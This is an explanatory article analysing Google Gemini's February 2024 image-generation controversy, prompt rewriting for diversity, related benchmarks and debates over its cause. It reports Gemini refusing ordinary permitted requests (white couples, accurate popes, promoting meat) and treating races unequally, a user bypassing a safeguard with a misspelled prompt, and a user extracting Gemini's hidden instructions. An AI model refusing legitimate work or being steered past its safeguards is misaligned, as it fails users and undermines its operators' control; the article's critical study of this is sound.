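# Google Gemini's 2024 image-generation controversy as a test of "woke AI" claims

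## What Gemini produced in February 2024 and how Google responded

In February 2024, users of Gemini, Google's AI chatbot, found that it drew Nazi-era German soldiers as Black and Asian, popes as women, and American Founding Fathers as Native American or Asian. It also refused some requests for pictures of white people. Google disabled Gemini's ability to generate pictures of people within days, and its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told staff that some of the app's responses were "completely unacceptable". Many critics blamed Google's internal politics, especially its commitment to diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI). Others blamed a crude technical fix for an older fault in image generators. The pictures were soon cited as evidence in a wider argument over whether AI is "woke".

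Gemini was Google's conversational app, known as Bard until February 2024. It created pictures using Imagen 2, a text-to-image model, which produces pictures from written descriptions. Software could change or expand a user's written request, or prompt, before it reached Imagen 2, a step called prompt rewriting.

Text-to-image models learn from captioned pictures and tend to reproduce whatever is common in them, often in exaggerated form. Robertson, in *Google apologizes for ‘missing the mark’ after Gemini generated racially diverse Nazis*, recalls a 2023 Washington Post investigation in which the prompt "a productive person" produced only white figures, nearly all of them men, while "a person at social services" produced only what looked like people of color. This is under-diversification, showing one kind of person where many would fit. A diversity intervention is any instruction or training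 meant to make a model show people of more races or both sexes, and Google had known for some time that it might need one. In 2022, its researchers cited "social and cultural exclusion and bias" among their concerns when the company decided against a public demonstration of the first Imagen, according to Associated Press' *Google says its AI image-generator would sometimes ‘overcompensate’ for diversity* (2024).

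### From launch to pause

Google opened image generation to Bard users in most countries on 1 February 2024, free of charge and in English. The announcement, *Bard’s latest updates*, promised "wide-ranging visuals" and filters to block pictures of named people. A week later the company relaunched the app as Gemini.

By Tuesday 20 February, screenshots of odd Gemini results were circulating on X. A former Google employee wrote that it was "embarrassingly hard to get Google Gemini to acknowledge that white people exist", and posted the results of his requests for a Swedish woman and an American woman. Right-wing accounts then turned to historical subjects. One post that spread widely showed four answers to a request for a portrait of a Founding Father: a Native American man in a headdress, a Black man, an Asian man and another man with dark skin, all in colonial dress. Elon Musk, who owns X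 and runs a competing AI company, and the psychologist Jordan Peterson both shared it, according to Anchorage Daily News' *Google takes down Gemini AI image generator after it created a female* (2024).

In its first statement, on Wednesday 21 February, Google conceded "inaccuracies in some historical image generation depictions" but said that generating a wide range of people was "generally a good thing because people around the world use it". *Google halts Gemini AI image tool weeks after launch as complaints surge* (Morris, 2024) quotes a post by Jack Krawczyk, who led the product. He wrote that Google designed the feature to reflect its global user base and would continue to do so for open-ended prompts, such as a person walking a dog. Historical prompts had "more nuance to them", he wrote, and Google would adjust for that. His post, written while the feature was still running, confirms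 that the variety was deliberate.

After defending Gemini for a day, Google announced on Thursday 22 February that it would pause all pictures of people and release an improved version "soon". On Friday Prabhakar Raghavan, the senior vice president in charge of search, published an apology and a short account of the causes. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, then spoke of a return within "the next couple of weeks, few weeks", but the pause lasted months. Over the weekend the complaints shifted to Gemini's written answers. Pichai addressed both the images and the written answers in a memo to staff on the evening of Tuesday 27 February, which Albergotti (2024) printed in full in *Google CEO calls AI tool’s controversial responses ‘completely unacceptable’*. Google confirmed that the memo was genuine. *Sundar Pichai blasts Google staff for offending customers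 with Gemini AI bias* (Hetzner, 2024) reported that the company declined to add anything to it.

### The fall in Alphabet's shares

Accounts of the damage often cite a large loss in the market value of Alphabet, Google's parent company, but the figures differ. The lowest, "more than $70 billion", is the loss at the worst point of Monday 26 February, when the shares fell by up to 4.4%, to $137.57, according to Fox Business' *Google parent company value plummets losing $70 billion after Gemini AI scandal*. A later Fox Business report, *Google loses $96B in value on Gemini fallout as CEO does damage*, measured from the pause on 22 February until just after Pichai's memo and found a fall of 5.4%, from $1.798 trillion to $1.702 trillion. Another commentator, using Monday's price, put the change over five days at only about 1.5%.

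These figures are consistent. A stock that falls about 4% in a day but is down only 1.5% over the week must have risen earlier in the week, when the screenshots were spreading, or recovered a little before the commentator looked. Measuring from the pause gives the larger drop.

Over the longer of the two Fox Business windows, the S&P 500 lost 0.3% and the Nasdaq 0.6%, so the wider market did not drag Alphabet down. The timing makes Gemini a plausible cause of at least part of the fall, but doesn't establish how large a part. None of these reports separates the effect of the scandal from that of other doubts investors may have had about Google's position in AI. The phrase "prompted a $90 billion selloff" in Quiroz-Gutierrez (2024), *Sergey Brin, who ‘kind of came out of retirement’ to work on*, is stronger than the evidence allows.

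### Historical scenes with the wrong people

The complaints treated as one problem three failures that may have had different causes. The most famous was over-diversification, in which Gemini varied people's race or sex even when the prompt or the facts determined it.

Most of the evidence began as screenshots from people with a point to make, and the Associated Press could not verify which prompts had produced the best-known ones. But reporters got similar results when they tried Gemini themselves. CNN's *Google halts AI tool’s ability to produce images of people after backlash* (2024) reports that Gemini produced a man and a woman, neither of them white, when CNN asked for a pope on 21 February. Robertson asked for a US senator from the 1800s and got what appeared to be Black and Native American women, under a line from Gemini promising "diverse" senators. The first woman to serve in the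 Senate, who was white, took her seat in 1922. A colleague of Robertson's asked for a German soldier from 1943 and got what looked like a white man, a Black man and an Asian woman.

Gemini at first refused the request from the user whose images of German soldiers went viral. He tried again with a misspelling, "German Solidier", and Gemini produced the pictures, according to The New York Times' *Google stops AI from creating human images after inaccuracies*. Some safeguard against the subject seems to have been in place already, and the misspelling got past it.

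Results also varied a good deal between attempts. Robertson's request for "the Founding Fathers" produced group portraits of almost exclusively white men on the same day that others were posting the opposite. One user reported that asking for accuracy made his Founding Fathers even less accurate. Engadget's *Google explains why Gemini's image generation feature overcorrected for diversity* reports that when its reporters asked for a historically accurate version of their earlier popes, Gemini refused to draw any.

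Not every picture in the viral posts was a mistake of this kind. The prompt "an American woman" doesn't specify race, and Robertson, whose own batch for that prompt included two women who looked white, points out that the question there is how a handful of invented portraits should represent a mixed population. Judging that requires the proportions over many requests, which the posts did not supply. Over-diversification also occurred outside historical prompts. When CNN asked for a "white farmer in the South", Gemini offered farmers of "a variety of genders and ethnicities", even though the prompt specified race. The same reporters' request for an Irish grandmother in a Dublin pub produced elderly white women.

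### Refusals to draw white people

In other cases Gemini produced no picture at all. Engadget reports that users asked for a "glamour shot" of a couple, changing only the word for the couple's ethnicity or nationality. Gemini produced pictures of Chinese, Jewish and South African couples but not of a white couple. Another user got a refusal for a white family and a picture for a Black family. When Fox News Digital asked several times for a picture of a white person, Gemini replied each time in similar terms that such a picture "reinforces harmful stereotypes and generalizations about people based on their race". In further tests described in Fox Business' *Google apologizes after new Gemini AI refuses to show pictures, achievements of*, Gemini produced pictures celebrating Native Americans and Asians, and white people appeared to be the only group refused.

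When a Daily Dot reporter asked for a white person or a Black person, however, Gemini declined both requests on the ground that it could not create images "based solely on someone's race or ethnicity". That rule would be overcautious but even-handed if Gemini applied it to everyone. Its responses to requests for couples and families show that it did not always do so. How often it made exceptions is unknown, because each report describes only a few exchanges and Gemini could answer the same prompt differently for different users.

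The refusals are arguably more serious for the argument about bias than the images of Nazi soldiers. A Black soldier in a German uniform is absurd, and it is hard to see whose purpose the image serves. Refusing to draw a white couple while drawing a Chinese one treats users unequally, whatever the cause.

### Text answers

The third failure was in a text answer and did not involve Imagen 2. On 25 February the pollster Nate Silver posted Gemini's reply to the question "Who negatively impacted society more, Elon tweeting memes or Hitler?" Gemini answered that it was not possible to say. BGR's *Social Justice Activism Has Made Google Gemini Into A Laughingstock* gives the fuller text, which described Musk's tweets as insensitive and harmful in the eyes of critics, noted that Hitler's actions "led to the deaths of millions of people", and left the ranking to each individual. News reports described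 this as equating the two men, which is not quite right, because Gemini gave the relevant facts but did not draw the conclusion that follows from them.

NPR's *Google CEO Pichai says Gemini's AI image results "offended our users"* records a similar answer, in which Gemini replied that it was difficult to say whether libertarians or Stalin had done more harm. Gemini also replied that it was difficult to say whether Stalin was worse than Libs of TikTok, a conservative social media account. Fox News repeated the question about Libs of TikTok and got nearly the same reply. Users also reported that Gemini would not help to promote meat, write a brief about fossil fuels or sell a goldfish, according to a list in Stratechery, a newsletter on the technology business. A chatbot that habitually balances both sides will answer trick questions, such as those about Hitler and memes, badly whatever its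 politics, but that habit does not explain the refused tasks as easily.

Google corrected several of these answers within days. NDTV's *Gemini AI's Stance On Elon Musk And Hitler Shocks Internet* (2024) wrongly applied Google's best-known comment on them, that a reply was "appalling and inappropriate", to the answer about Musk. Fox News had already reported the same words as Google's comment on a different answer, in which Gemini called the question of whether pedophilia is wrong "multifaceted".

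### What Google admitted, and what it left out

Raghavan's post, *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (2024), remains the fullest account Google gave that month. He said the tuning meant to vary the people in Gemini's pictures didn't account for cases that "should clearly not show a range", and that the model became "way more cautious than we intended" over time and mistook harmless prompts for sensitive ones. He wrote that someone who asks for football players may well want a variety of people, but someone who asks for "a white veterinarian with a dog", or for people in a particular historical setting, should get exactly that. By this standard the popes and CNN's white farmer were failures, and Raghavan didn't dispute this. He added that Google had never wanted Gemini to refuse pictures of any particular group, and he promised "extensive testing" before the feature came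 back.

Pichai's memo was broader but gave less explanation. He addressed "problematic text and image responses", wrote that some had "shown bias", and promised a better launch process, revised product guidelines, "robust evals and red-teaming", technical recommendations, and unspecified structural changes. Evals are standard tests of how a model behaves, and red-teaming means having people deliberately try to make it misbehave.

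Google had already claimed to have done the kind of red-teaming it now promised. Its launch post for the image model, *New and better ways to create images with Imagen 2*, described "extensive adversarial testing and red teaming" for harmful and problematic content. The testers may have looked for violence and nudity without trying prompts such as a request for a pope. Sergey Brin, Google's co-founder, told an audience soon afterwards that the failure was "mostly due to not thorough testing", as Quiroz-Gutierrez reports. Neither Raghavan nor Pichai explained how a fault that users could find with a one-line prompt got through, or whether anyone at Google had seen it before the launch.

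The second error Raghavan described, growing caution, does not account for the lopsided refusals either. It would explain why Gemini turned down more prompts, but not why it treated a request for a white couple as sensitive and one for a Chinese couple as acceptable. The Associated Press found independent evidence of caution on subjects other than race: Gemini declined its requests for pictures of the Arab Spring, the George Floyd protests and Tiananmen Square. But the test took place on 23 February, after Google had switched off pictures of people, which weakens this evidence, even though Gemini's stated reason in one case was the "trivialisation of sensitive topics".

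Raghavan's document covered only pictures, and Pichai's acknowledged the text answers without explaining what caused them. In June, three Republican senators, Cynthia Lummis, Michael Lee and J.D. Vance, complained in a letter (U.S. Senate, 2024) that Google had still issued no public statement about the text answers. That was a bit harsh, since spokespeople had commented to Fox News on individual answers in February, but they had apologized without giving an explanation.

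Raghavan used the word "tuning" for whatever made Gemini vary the people in its pictures. It could mean further training of Imagen 2 itself or an instruction to reword each prompt before Imagen 2 received it. On 28 February, the Montana Department of Justice (2024) asked Google whether Gemini inserted additional terms into certain users' prompts to get more diverse results and, if so, how it told those users.

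## How a correction for bias produces false history

The hidden words that the Montana Department of Justice asked about had a precedent. On 18 July 2022 OpenAI announced a technique to make the people drawn by DALL-E 2, its text-to-image model, more varied. OpenAI's *Reducing bias and improving safety in DALL·E 2* said only that the technique worked "at the system level", on prompts that describe a person without specifying race or gender, such as "firefighter". In OpenAI's own evaluation, users were 12 times as likely to say that the pictures included people of diverse backgrounds after the change.

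Users worked out the method the same day. *A Sign That Spells* (Offert and Phan, 2022) describes how Andy Baio typed the unfinished prompt "a sign that spells" and got people holding signs with words such as "woman", "black" and "Asian", which OpenAI's software had added to the end of his prompt. Richard Zhang of Adobe Research tried "a person holding a sign that says" and got a Black woman whose sign said "BLACK", according to a news report in the AI Incident Database. Offert and Phan write that the technique "did not fix the model but the user", because it changed users' prompts while DALL-E 2 itself was the same as the week before.

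The process probably worked like this. A user typed "a firefighter". Software found no race or sex in the prompt and, on only some requests, added a word or two such as "Black" or "female". DALL-E 2 then received a single string of text, with nothing marking the added words, and drew what it described. The user saw only the original prompt and the finished picture. This method avoids the expense of retraining the image model.

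By 2023 OpenAI was using a language model to rewrite prompts. The *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023) explains that ChatGPT turns a vague request into a detailed prompt and sends it to DALL-E 3. The people in early testers' pictures had been mostly white, young and female, so OpenAI tuned ChatGPT to specify more diverse people, but only where the request left the matter open. OpenAI warned that such rewriting may change a prompt's meaning. In its example, a scene of tiny potato kings and their potato citizens had acquired "a middle-aged Filipino man with tan skin" and a young white woman with freckles. The scene wasn't historical, but the software made the same mistake that later embarrassed Google, adding human variety where the prompt had no place for it.

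A small change in wording could determine whether a prompt was rewritten to include diversity. In *Rendering misrepresentation*, Baum and Villasenor (2024) read the rewritten prompts that DALL-E 3 was working from. "A group of rich people" became "a diverse group of elegantly dressed people", and slightly fewer than half of the 20 resulting pictures showed some diversity. When they dropped the words "a group of", the rewritten prompt no longer mentioned diversity. Their 20 pictures of "a successful person" all seemed to show young white men, although the rewritten prompts had specified neither race nor sex. The image model had supplied both, and defaults like these were why companies had wanted a correction.

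### Three accounts of Gemini's system

Google described its method only as "tuning", without explaining what that involved. Krawczyk had also promised to "further tune" Gemini for historical subjects. OpenAI uses the same word for rewording ChatGPT's system prompt, the standing instructions that a chatbot receives before the user's message.

A second account came from Gemini itself, when Conor Grogan, a user of X, posted instructions about diversity that he had extracted from the chatbot. Ars Technica's *Google’s hidden AI diversity prompts lead to outcry over historically inaccurate images* (2024) mentions a claim of this kind, without naming the user, and calls it consistent with how system prompts work. The article adds that Gemini seemed to insert terms such as "South Asian" or "non-binary" before the prompt reached the image model. But a chatbot asked for its instructions can produce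 fluent text that nobody at the company wrote, and a plausible invention would also be consistent with how system prompts work. Willison (2023), in *Now add a walrus*, discussed a leaked system prompt for DALL-E 3, and in that case OpenAI's system card at least confirms that the company used a system prompt to vary the people in pictures. Google has published nothing comparable that could be used to check Grogan's text.

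The most detailed account is Mike Solana's *Google's Culture of Fear*, which relied on unnamed people close to the project. According to them, Gemini passed each request for a picture to a smaller language model used only to rewrite prompts. Google had trained this rewriter on examples generated by a third language model, which worked from a several-page "preamble" on diversity. The training used LoRA, a method that adjusts only a small set of added parameters. The rewriter would turn a request for an auto mechanic into prompts for an Asian mechanic laughing, an African American woman with a wrench, and a Native American in a hard hat. Software then checked the prompts against rules on matters such as self-harm and children, the image model drew the pictures, and a second check followed.

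Solana's piece is openly hostile to Google, and he published no documents to support the design he describes. The design is believable, though, because OpenAI had tested something similar for DALL-E 3. It fine-tuned GPT-3.5 to act as a second rewriter, which scored better than the system prompt alone (77.1 against 64.0 on an internal scale). OpenAI launched without it, partly for reasons of speed.

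Solana's account and Grogan's are hard to reconcile. If the long diversity text was used only to generate training examples, the Gemini that users talked to had no copy of it to recite. Grogan's text would then be an invention or belong to another part of the system. In both accounts, a language model added descriptions of people to prompts before Imagen 2 received them. Gemini's replies support this shared point, since its text reply to CNN's request for a white farmer included the phrase "a variety of genders and ethnicities". Prompt rewriting is therefore the most likely mechanism, though Google has not confirmed it and the details remain unsettled.

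### Four soldiers, four labels

An example with invented numbers, not Gemini's actual settings, shows why such a system fails on history. Suppose a user always gets four pictures. For each picture, a rewriter adds one of four ethnic labels to the prompt, chosen at random with equal chances, whatever the prompt says. One of the labels is "white", and the picture always matches the label.

Assigning each picture a random racial label gives roughly the spread the system's designers wanted for "a doctor". For "1943 German soldier", each picture has a 1 in 4 chance of showing a white man, so the chance that all four do is (1/4)^4, or about 0.4%. The chance that none of them does is (3/4)^4, or about 32%. Even if the chance of the "white" label were raised from 25% to 60%, all four soldiers would be white only about 13% of the time.

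A check in front of the rewriter could stop it from adding a label when the prompt or the facts already fix a person's race. If the check recognizes the German soldier 95% of the time, and the image model draws white soldiers without a label, the share of sets with at least one wrong soldier falls from 99.6% to about 5%. That is a large improvement, but it still leaves errors for users who have started hunting for them. The check can also wrongly treat the race of "a CEO" as fixed, in which case the rewriter adds no label and the row of white men comes back.

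Gemini was less consistent than this. Robertson's images of nearly all-white groups of Founding Fathers suggest that it changed some prompts and left others alone, as DALL-E 2 had done.

Rewriting does not explain the refusals, which Raghavan listed as a separate error. A rewriter that mishandled "a white couple" would return a picture of the wrong couple rather than a lecture about stereotypes, so some other part of the system must have declined the request. OpenAI, for example, lists four places where a request for a DALL-E 3 picture can fail: the chatbot may refuse, a classifier may flag the text, a blocklist may catch a word, or a second classifier may block the finished picture. When OpenAI ran 500 prompts likely to produce public figures, ChatGPT refused 33.8% of them and the image component another 29.0%. Solana's sources describe Gemini's safety checks but mention none that concerned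 race. One guess is that a long text in praise of diversity led Gemini to treat a request for white people alone as a breach of its rules.

### Measuring the loss of accuracy

Wan, Wu and colleagues published the first measurement of the problem later in 2024, in *The Factuality Tax of Diversity-Intervened Text-to-Image Generation*. Their benchmark, DoFaiR, covers 756 groups of people in real historical events, 600 to test race and 156 to test gender. GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, proposed the events and labelled who took part, using passages from Wikipedia. Two volunteers checked 130 entries and found about 93% of the labels correct.

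The researchers asked DALL-E 3 and Stable Diffusion 2.0, an openly available model, for the faces of each group. They then repeated the request with one of two diversity interventions. One, adapted from Bianchi and colleagues' *Easily Accessible Text-to-Image Generation Amplifies Demographic Stereotypes at Large Scale* (2022), added "from diverse racial groups". The other added a clause saying that anyone could belong to the group "irrespective of their skin color or races". The gender tests used matching wording.

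A classifier sorted the faces in each picture into seven racial groups. One accuracy score is the share of those groups that the picture correctly includes or leaves out. If only white people took part in an event and the picture shows white, Black and East Asian faces, it scores five out of seven, or 71%.

| Text added to the request | DALL-E 3 | Stable Diffusion 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 64.9% | 63.7% |
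| "from diverse racial groups" | 56.6% | 58.6% |
| "irrespective of their skin color or races" | 56.4% | 60.8% |
| First instruction plus retrieved facts | 68.6% | not run |
| Second instruction plus retrieved facts | 69.5% | not run |

For DALL-E 3 the loss is a little over 8 points, or about 0.6 of a racial group per picture. That is a real but moderate decline, and the models were already poor at history without any mention of diversity. The paper's headline figures sound more dramatic. One of them, a 181.66% rise in divergence from the true level of diversity, is the mean of four relative changes for DALL-E 3. The two for race are about 50% and 63%. The two for gender exceed 300% because they start from a very small number, and one of them comes from a row identical to a row for Stable Diffusion, which looks like a copying error.

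As a remedy, Wan and colleagues had a language model read Wikipedia passages about the event, identify who had taken part, and add that to the prompt alongside the diversity instruction. Accuracy on race rose above its starting level. Telling the language model only to "think step by step" helped much less. In some cases it correctly identified that only men had been present, then planned how to change that because the instruction called for diversity. Identifying the facts is therefore not enough if the diversity instruction still takes priority over them.

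Wan and colleagues could not test Gemini because Google had turned off its ability to generate images of people. Their baseline for DALL-E 3 also has a flaw that they don't mention. They used the default settings of OpenAI's programming interface, and a developer's post on the company's forum, *Dalle-3 is unusable via API*, quotes documentation stating that DALL-E 3 rewrites every prompt and that users cannot turn this off. In another thread, *API Image Generation in Dall-E-3 changes my original prompt without my permission*, an OpenAI employee explained that the company does this because it trained the model on very detailed prompts, and the model works best with them. The baseline prompts, which were meant to be unmodified, had therefore almost certainly been rewritten, and the rewriting may have added diversity. If it did, the 8 points measure only the added effect of a second intervention,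 and the full effect is probably larger.

The team ran Stable Diffusion directly, which gives a cleaner comparison. It lost 3 to 5 points on race, so the effect doesn't depend on OpenAI's rewriter. Its baseline was also close to DALL-E 3's, which is weak evidence that the hidden rewriting had done little damage. DALL-E 3 returned the rewritten prompt with each picture, and those prompts could have settled the question. Rerunning the test is now harder because DALL-E 3 stopped working on Microsoft's cloud service on 4 March 2026, according to the company's *Prompt transformation*.

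### Too much variety and too little

DoFaiR covers only history, where too much variety is the obvious danger. *Beyond Overcorrection* (Friedrich, Welsch and colleagues, 2025) aims to measure both too much variety and too little, using a benchmark called DivBench. Of its 60 prompts, 20 leave race and sex open, 20 specify sex and 20 specify race. Nine models each generated 100 pictures per prompt.

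The results are scored by precision and recall. Precision is the share of the categories shown that are correct, so low precision means over-diversification. If a model draws both men and women for "pope", precision on sex is 50%, because only one of the two categories is correct. Recall is the share of the correct categories that are shown, so low recall means under-diversification. If every "CEO" is a man, precision is 100% but recall is 50%, because women are missing.

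Nearly all the models had high precision and many had poor recall, so a year after Gemini's failure the usual fault was still the older one, too little diversity. The exception was Adobe's Firefly, which over-diversified but had the best recall and the best combined score. The combined score weighs the two faults equally. The Gemini of February 2024 might have done rather well on it, which suggests that the public did not weigh the faults equally.

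Friedrich and colleagues then tried several corrections on Stable Diffusion 3.5. One steered pictures toward a randomly chosen sex or race whatever the prompt said, much like the rewriter in the example above, and this lowered precision. In another, a language model completed a sentence about what a pope's face, for example, looks like. It did this several times, and software added the majority answer to the prompt. Prompt rewriting probably caused Gemini's trouble, but with this check of context it had the best precision and recall of everything they tried on that model.

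DivBench is a small test, with sixty prompts, and some of its labels are doubtful. For example, it includes "Olympic medal winner" among the prompts that supposedly fix a person's race. The paper also names Imagen 3 as the model behind the Gemini incident, but Raghavan wrote that it was Imagen 2. Imagen 3 reached Gemini's users only months later, as Tom's Hardware's *Google renames its AI image generation tool to Imagen 3* reports. DivBench's finding that Imagen under-diversified therefore applies to Imagen 3, not to the model Gemini used in February 2024.

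Later evidence supports this. In *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People*, Balestrio (2026) tested Google's Gemini Flash 2.5 Image and OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5 as they stood in January 2026. He requested 3,200 photorealistic pictures with four plain prompts, such as "a person" and "someone". Software classified about 96% of the people in Google's pictures as white, and 97% in OpenAI's. The random rewriter in the example would have produced 25%. The software classified no one in Google's 1,600 pictures as Black or Asian. Women made up 93.7% of the people in Google's pictures, while men made up 70.6% in OpenAI's.

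Race classifiers are crude, and Balestrio's separate skin-tone measurements show more variety in Google's pictures than the racial labels suggest. He also used the developer interface, which may lack whatever rewriting Google applies in the Gemini app. Still, his results show no trace of the correction that caused the trouble in 2024. He tested no historical prompts, so we can't tell from his results whether Google's model now draws a German soldier of 1943 correctly.

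### Must accuracy and diversity conflict?

In *Unsettling the Hegemony of Intention*, Shaw, Ye and colleagues (2025) object to framing the problem as a trade-off. They had 29 students at one American university use four interfaces to build collages on subjects such as World War II or "a Korean person". One interface rewrote prompts without telling the students, to diversify the people in the images. Its instructions came from an alleged leak of DALL-E's system prompt, not from Gemini. Another, called Agonistic, searched Wikipedia for disputes about the subject and offered several interpretations of the prompt, each with a source, a reason and a sample image. The student accepted or edited one interpretation, and the interface generated pictures from it.

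Participants often rejected the silently diversified pictures as false or inauthentic. One said that the people in pictures of the Chinese Communist Revolution looked modern, as if they "were slapped into the wrong time period". Participants cited diversity as a reason for choosing a picture slightly less often with silent rewriting than with a plain interface that did no rewriting. With Agonistic, they cited it for 48% of the pictures they chose, against 28% with silent rewriting (the paper's discussion section gives 45% and 24%). One participant, who was making a collage on women's suffrage, had hesitated to include women who weren't white because many American suffrage leaders held racist views. The participant decided to include them after organizations led by Black women came up in Agonistic, which made the picture both more diverse and more historically accurate.

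The objection succeeds for subjects like that one, where the familiar image leaves out people who were really there. It is much weaker for the popes and the German soldiers, where no overlooked history would justify treating what Gemini drew as typical. Shaw and colleagues reply that inaccuracy isn't always a fault, and point to the acclaimed musical *Hamilton*, in which actors of color play the Founding Fathers. But audiences at *Hamilton* know that the casting is a deliberate choice, while someone who asked Gemini for a historically accurate portrait had not asked for a reinterpretation.

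## Was Google's culture or its engineering to blame?

Prompt rewriting probably explains why Gemini drew a woman when asked for a pope, but not why Google released a system that produced such images. The culture explanation is that Google's internal politics and DEI practices caused the failure. The competing engineering explanation is that Google meant well but built its correction crudely and tested it too little.

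### What the critics claimed

Elon Musk, one of the best-known critics, blamed Jack Krawczyk, the product lead. Hetzner reports that Musk called him a "nut" and "a big part of why Google's AI is so racist and sexist". Musk was also advertising a rival product. He posted a cartoon, described in a news report in the AI Incident Database, that showed AI taking one of two paths. The path labeled "Maximum truth-seeking" had the logo of his own company, xAI, beside it, and the one labeled "Woke Racist" had those of OpenAI and Gemini.

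Paul Graham, a co-founder of the startup investor Y Combinator, wrote on X that the images were a self-portrait of Google's bureaucratic corporate culture. His complaint was at least as much about bureaucracy as about politics.

In a post of 23 February, Nate Silver wrote that Gemini was doing what its makers had told it to do, and that a request for Vikings or ice hockey players was "the base case, not an edge case". His main question was how such a large company had approved behavior that was so easy to predict.

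Ben Thompson, who writes Stratechery, quoted that post and tried to answer it. He had first attributed the pictures to fear of criticism, or "abject timidity" at best. Gemini's text answers changed his mind within a week, because he thought a timid company would not state such opinions. He compared Google to Microsoft, whose employees celebrated finishing Windows Phone 7 by parading a mock hearse for the iPhone. A monopoly had protected them from learning that they were losing, and Thompson argued that Google's search monopoly had likewise let it think it had a duty to tell users what to believe. He wanted Google to remove the employees who were pursuing a political program and the managers who had let them, up to and including Sundar Pichai.

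Block and Reingold (2024) interviewed former Google employees for *Google's Woke AI Wasn't a Mistake. We Know. We Were There*, an article in the online publication The Free Press. Shaun Maguire, who was a partner at the company's investment arm, Google Ventures, from 2016 to 2019, called the failure a symptom of something that had been "taking over the company for years". Other former employees said that Google discouraged them from hiring white men, and that engineers had to list the "DEI impact" of even the tiniest software fix. A former researcher at Google Brain, one of the company's AI labs, said that a model is "just a reflection of the people who trained it".

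These claims can be combined into one argument:

1. Gemini failed on ordinary prompts, not only on contrived ones.
2. Staff must therefore have seen it fail before the launch.
3. Google launched it anyway, because staff approved of the results or because objecting would have cost them too much.

### Did staff know before the launch?

Gemini failed on ordinary prompts, such as CNN's plain request for a pope and Robertson's for an 1800s senator. But it didn't fail every time. Robertson's request for the Founding Fathers produced a nearly all-white group, and when the Daily Dot asked for a photo of an American, Gemini drew people of all races, including white people. A caption in Block and Reingold's article therefore goes too far in saying that requests for popes, Nazis, knights and Founding Fathers "exclusively" produced people of color.

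The second step requires only that the fault was frequent. If just one historical prompt in five went wrong, a tester who tried 20 of them would have a probability of 0.8^20, or about 1%, of missing the fault. So if nobody at Google noticed it, hardly anybody can have tried such prompts. That is possible if the testers were looking for other faults. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that Sergey Brin blamed poor testing, and experts cited in The Guardian's *‘We Definitely Messed Up’* (2024) also thought that Google had tested Gemini too little. The safeguard that at first blocked the German soldier prompt is consistent with this explanation, because someone had apparently considered Nazi uniforms as an offensive subject without necessarily checking who would be shown wearing them.

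People close to the project told Solana that the team had been warned about "overdiversification" before the launch and knew how much the rewriting damaged the results of even harmless requests. If that is right, it settles the second step. But Solana doesn't report who gave the warnings, when they came or how the team answered, and he published no message that would confirm them. Raghavan's apology and Pichai's memo can't confirm his account, because both appeared before his article. Nor can the two former employees Block and Reingold name, because both left before the launch, Maguire in 2019 and David Kiferbaum, a business manager, in 2023.

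The inference is weaker for the refusals. Raghavan wrote that Gemini became too cautious "over time". He gave no dates, but if some of that change came after 1 February, testers could not have seen the refusals at their worst.

### Approval, fear or disorder

There is some evidence that staff approved. Krawczyk's post confirmed that Google wanted variety for open-ended prompts, but he also said that historical prompts needed different treatment, and no one at Google publicly defended the image of the Black German soldier. When Solana suggested that diversity was a central part of the product, however, one of his sources agreed and said, "we spend probably half of our engineering hours on this". Others told him that the team had drawn the wrong lesson afterwards, believing the problem was that Black and Asian Nazis offended people of color, not that Gemini left white people out. A team with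 that outlook might have seen nothing wrong with the refusals. Solana doesn't name any of these sources, and the account of the team's lesson is their description of what colleagues believed.

The evidence of fear is more public. In 2017 Google fired James Damore, a software engineer who had written a memo arguing that the company's left-wing bias made some ideas "too sacred to be honestly discussed". Google said it fired him for advancing "harmful gender stereotypes". Maguire told Block and Reingold that the firing "emboldened" colleagues with an ideological agenda, and Kiferbaum said he felt pressure to recruit minorities after it. Google Ventures called Maguire's claims about his time there "baseless and factually inaccurate" and said it hires and promotes solely on merit.

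Most of this testimony is about hiring and promotion. An engineer who believes that race decides promotions may well hesitate to point out that a model draws too few white people, but none of the former employees describes that happening. Block and Reingold also report that 88% of political donations by Google employees in 2020 went to Democrats, but this doesn't establish whether anyone's politics affected what Gemini drew. The claim about "DEI impact" bears more directly on the product. If engineers had to consider how each change affected diversity but not historical accuracy, reviewers would tend to catch problems with diversity and miss historical errors. The article does not reproduce such a form, so readers cannot confirm from it that one existed or see what it asked.

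Solana thinks DEI was out of control on some teams, but he calls "woke lunacy" only a symptom of larger problems, chiefly that "nobody's in charge". Nearly everyone he interviewed used the phrase "culture of fear", about the company's lack of innovation as well as its politics. They described teams that rarely worked together. The Responsible AI team championed the rewriting system, while the Trust and Safety staff who worked on generated content did not build on policies that the Search team had developed over many years. The Gemini team lost or ignored offers of help from colleagues elsewhere. No one he spoke to could name a person responsible for the failure, which counts against Musk's attack on Krawczyk.

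Haste would also explain the launch. Within about two weeks, Google launched image generation, renamed the app and announced a new model, Gemini 1.5. Albergotti took the mistakes as a sign of how much competition had rushed a slow company. A hurried, badly coordinated team could have released this product whatever its members thought about race. Approval, fear, haste and disorder would each explain the launch, so we can't infer from the launch alone which of them led to it, and the direction of the errors is better evidence.

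### The case for an engineering failure

According to the engineering explanation, Google had a legitimate aim but used a method that ignored context, which produced a result nobody wanted.

Casey Newton defended Google's aim in Platformer's *Google hits pause on Gemini’s people pictures*. He argued that a chatbot with users worldwide often doesn't know who is asking or whom they expect to see, so offering several kinds of people raises the chance that one of the pictures will suit. He added that rewriting prompts also compensates for biased training pictures. Newton quoted Dave Willner, a former head of trust and safety at OpenAI, who said the intervention "wasn't exactly elegant". Willner thought the problem could be solved with a lot of work, but that Google's staff probably had too few resources and too little time to do it. Albergotti wrote that, as he understood it, nobody had set out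 to turn the pope into a woman. He attributed the errors to the "software guardrails" around the model and concluded that the affair "isn't really about bias".

Willner was guessing, and his guess seems to conflict with the claim that half the engineering hours went into diversity. Both could be right if the team spent most of those hours on producing variety and very few on recognizing where it didn't belong.

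The one-sided refusals that Engadget reported are harder to explain as the result of software ignoring context, because such software would have treated a white couple and a Chinese couple alike. Newton attributed the refusals to prompt rewriting, which can't account for them by itself. He also suspected that they were a bug and not a policy, and hoped that Google would say so. Raghavan did the next day, but calling the refusals a bug doesn't explain why they affected one race and not another.

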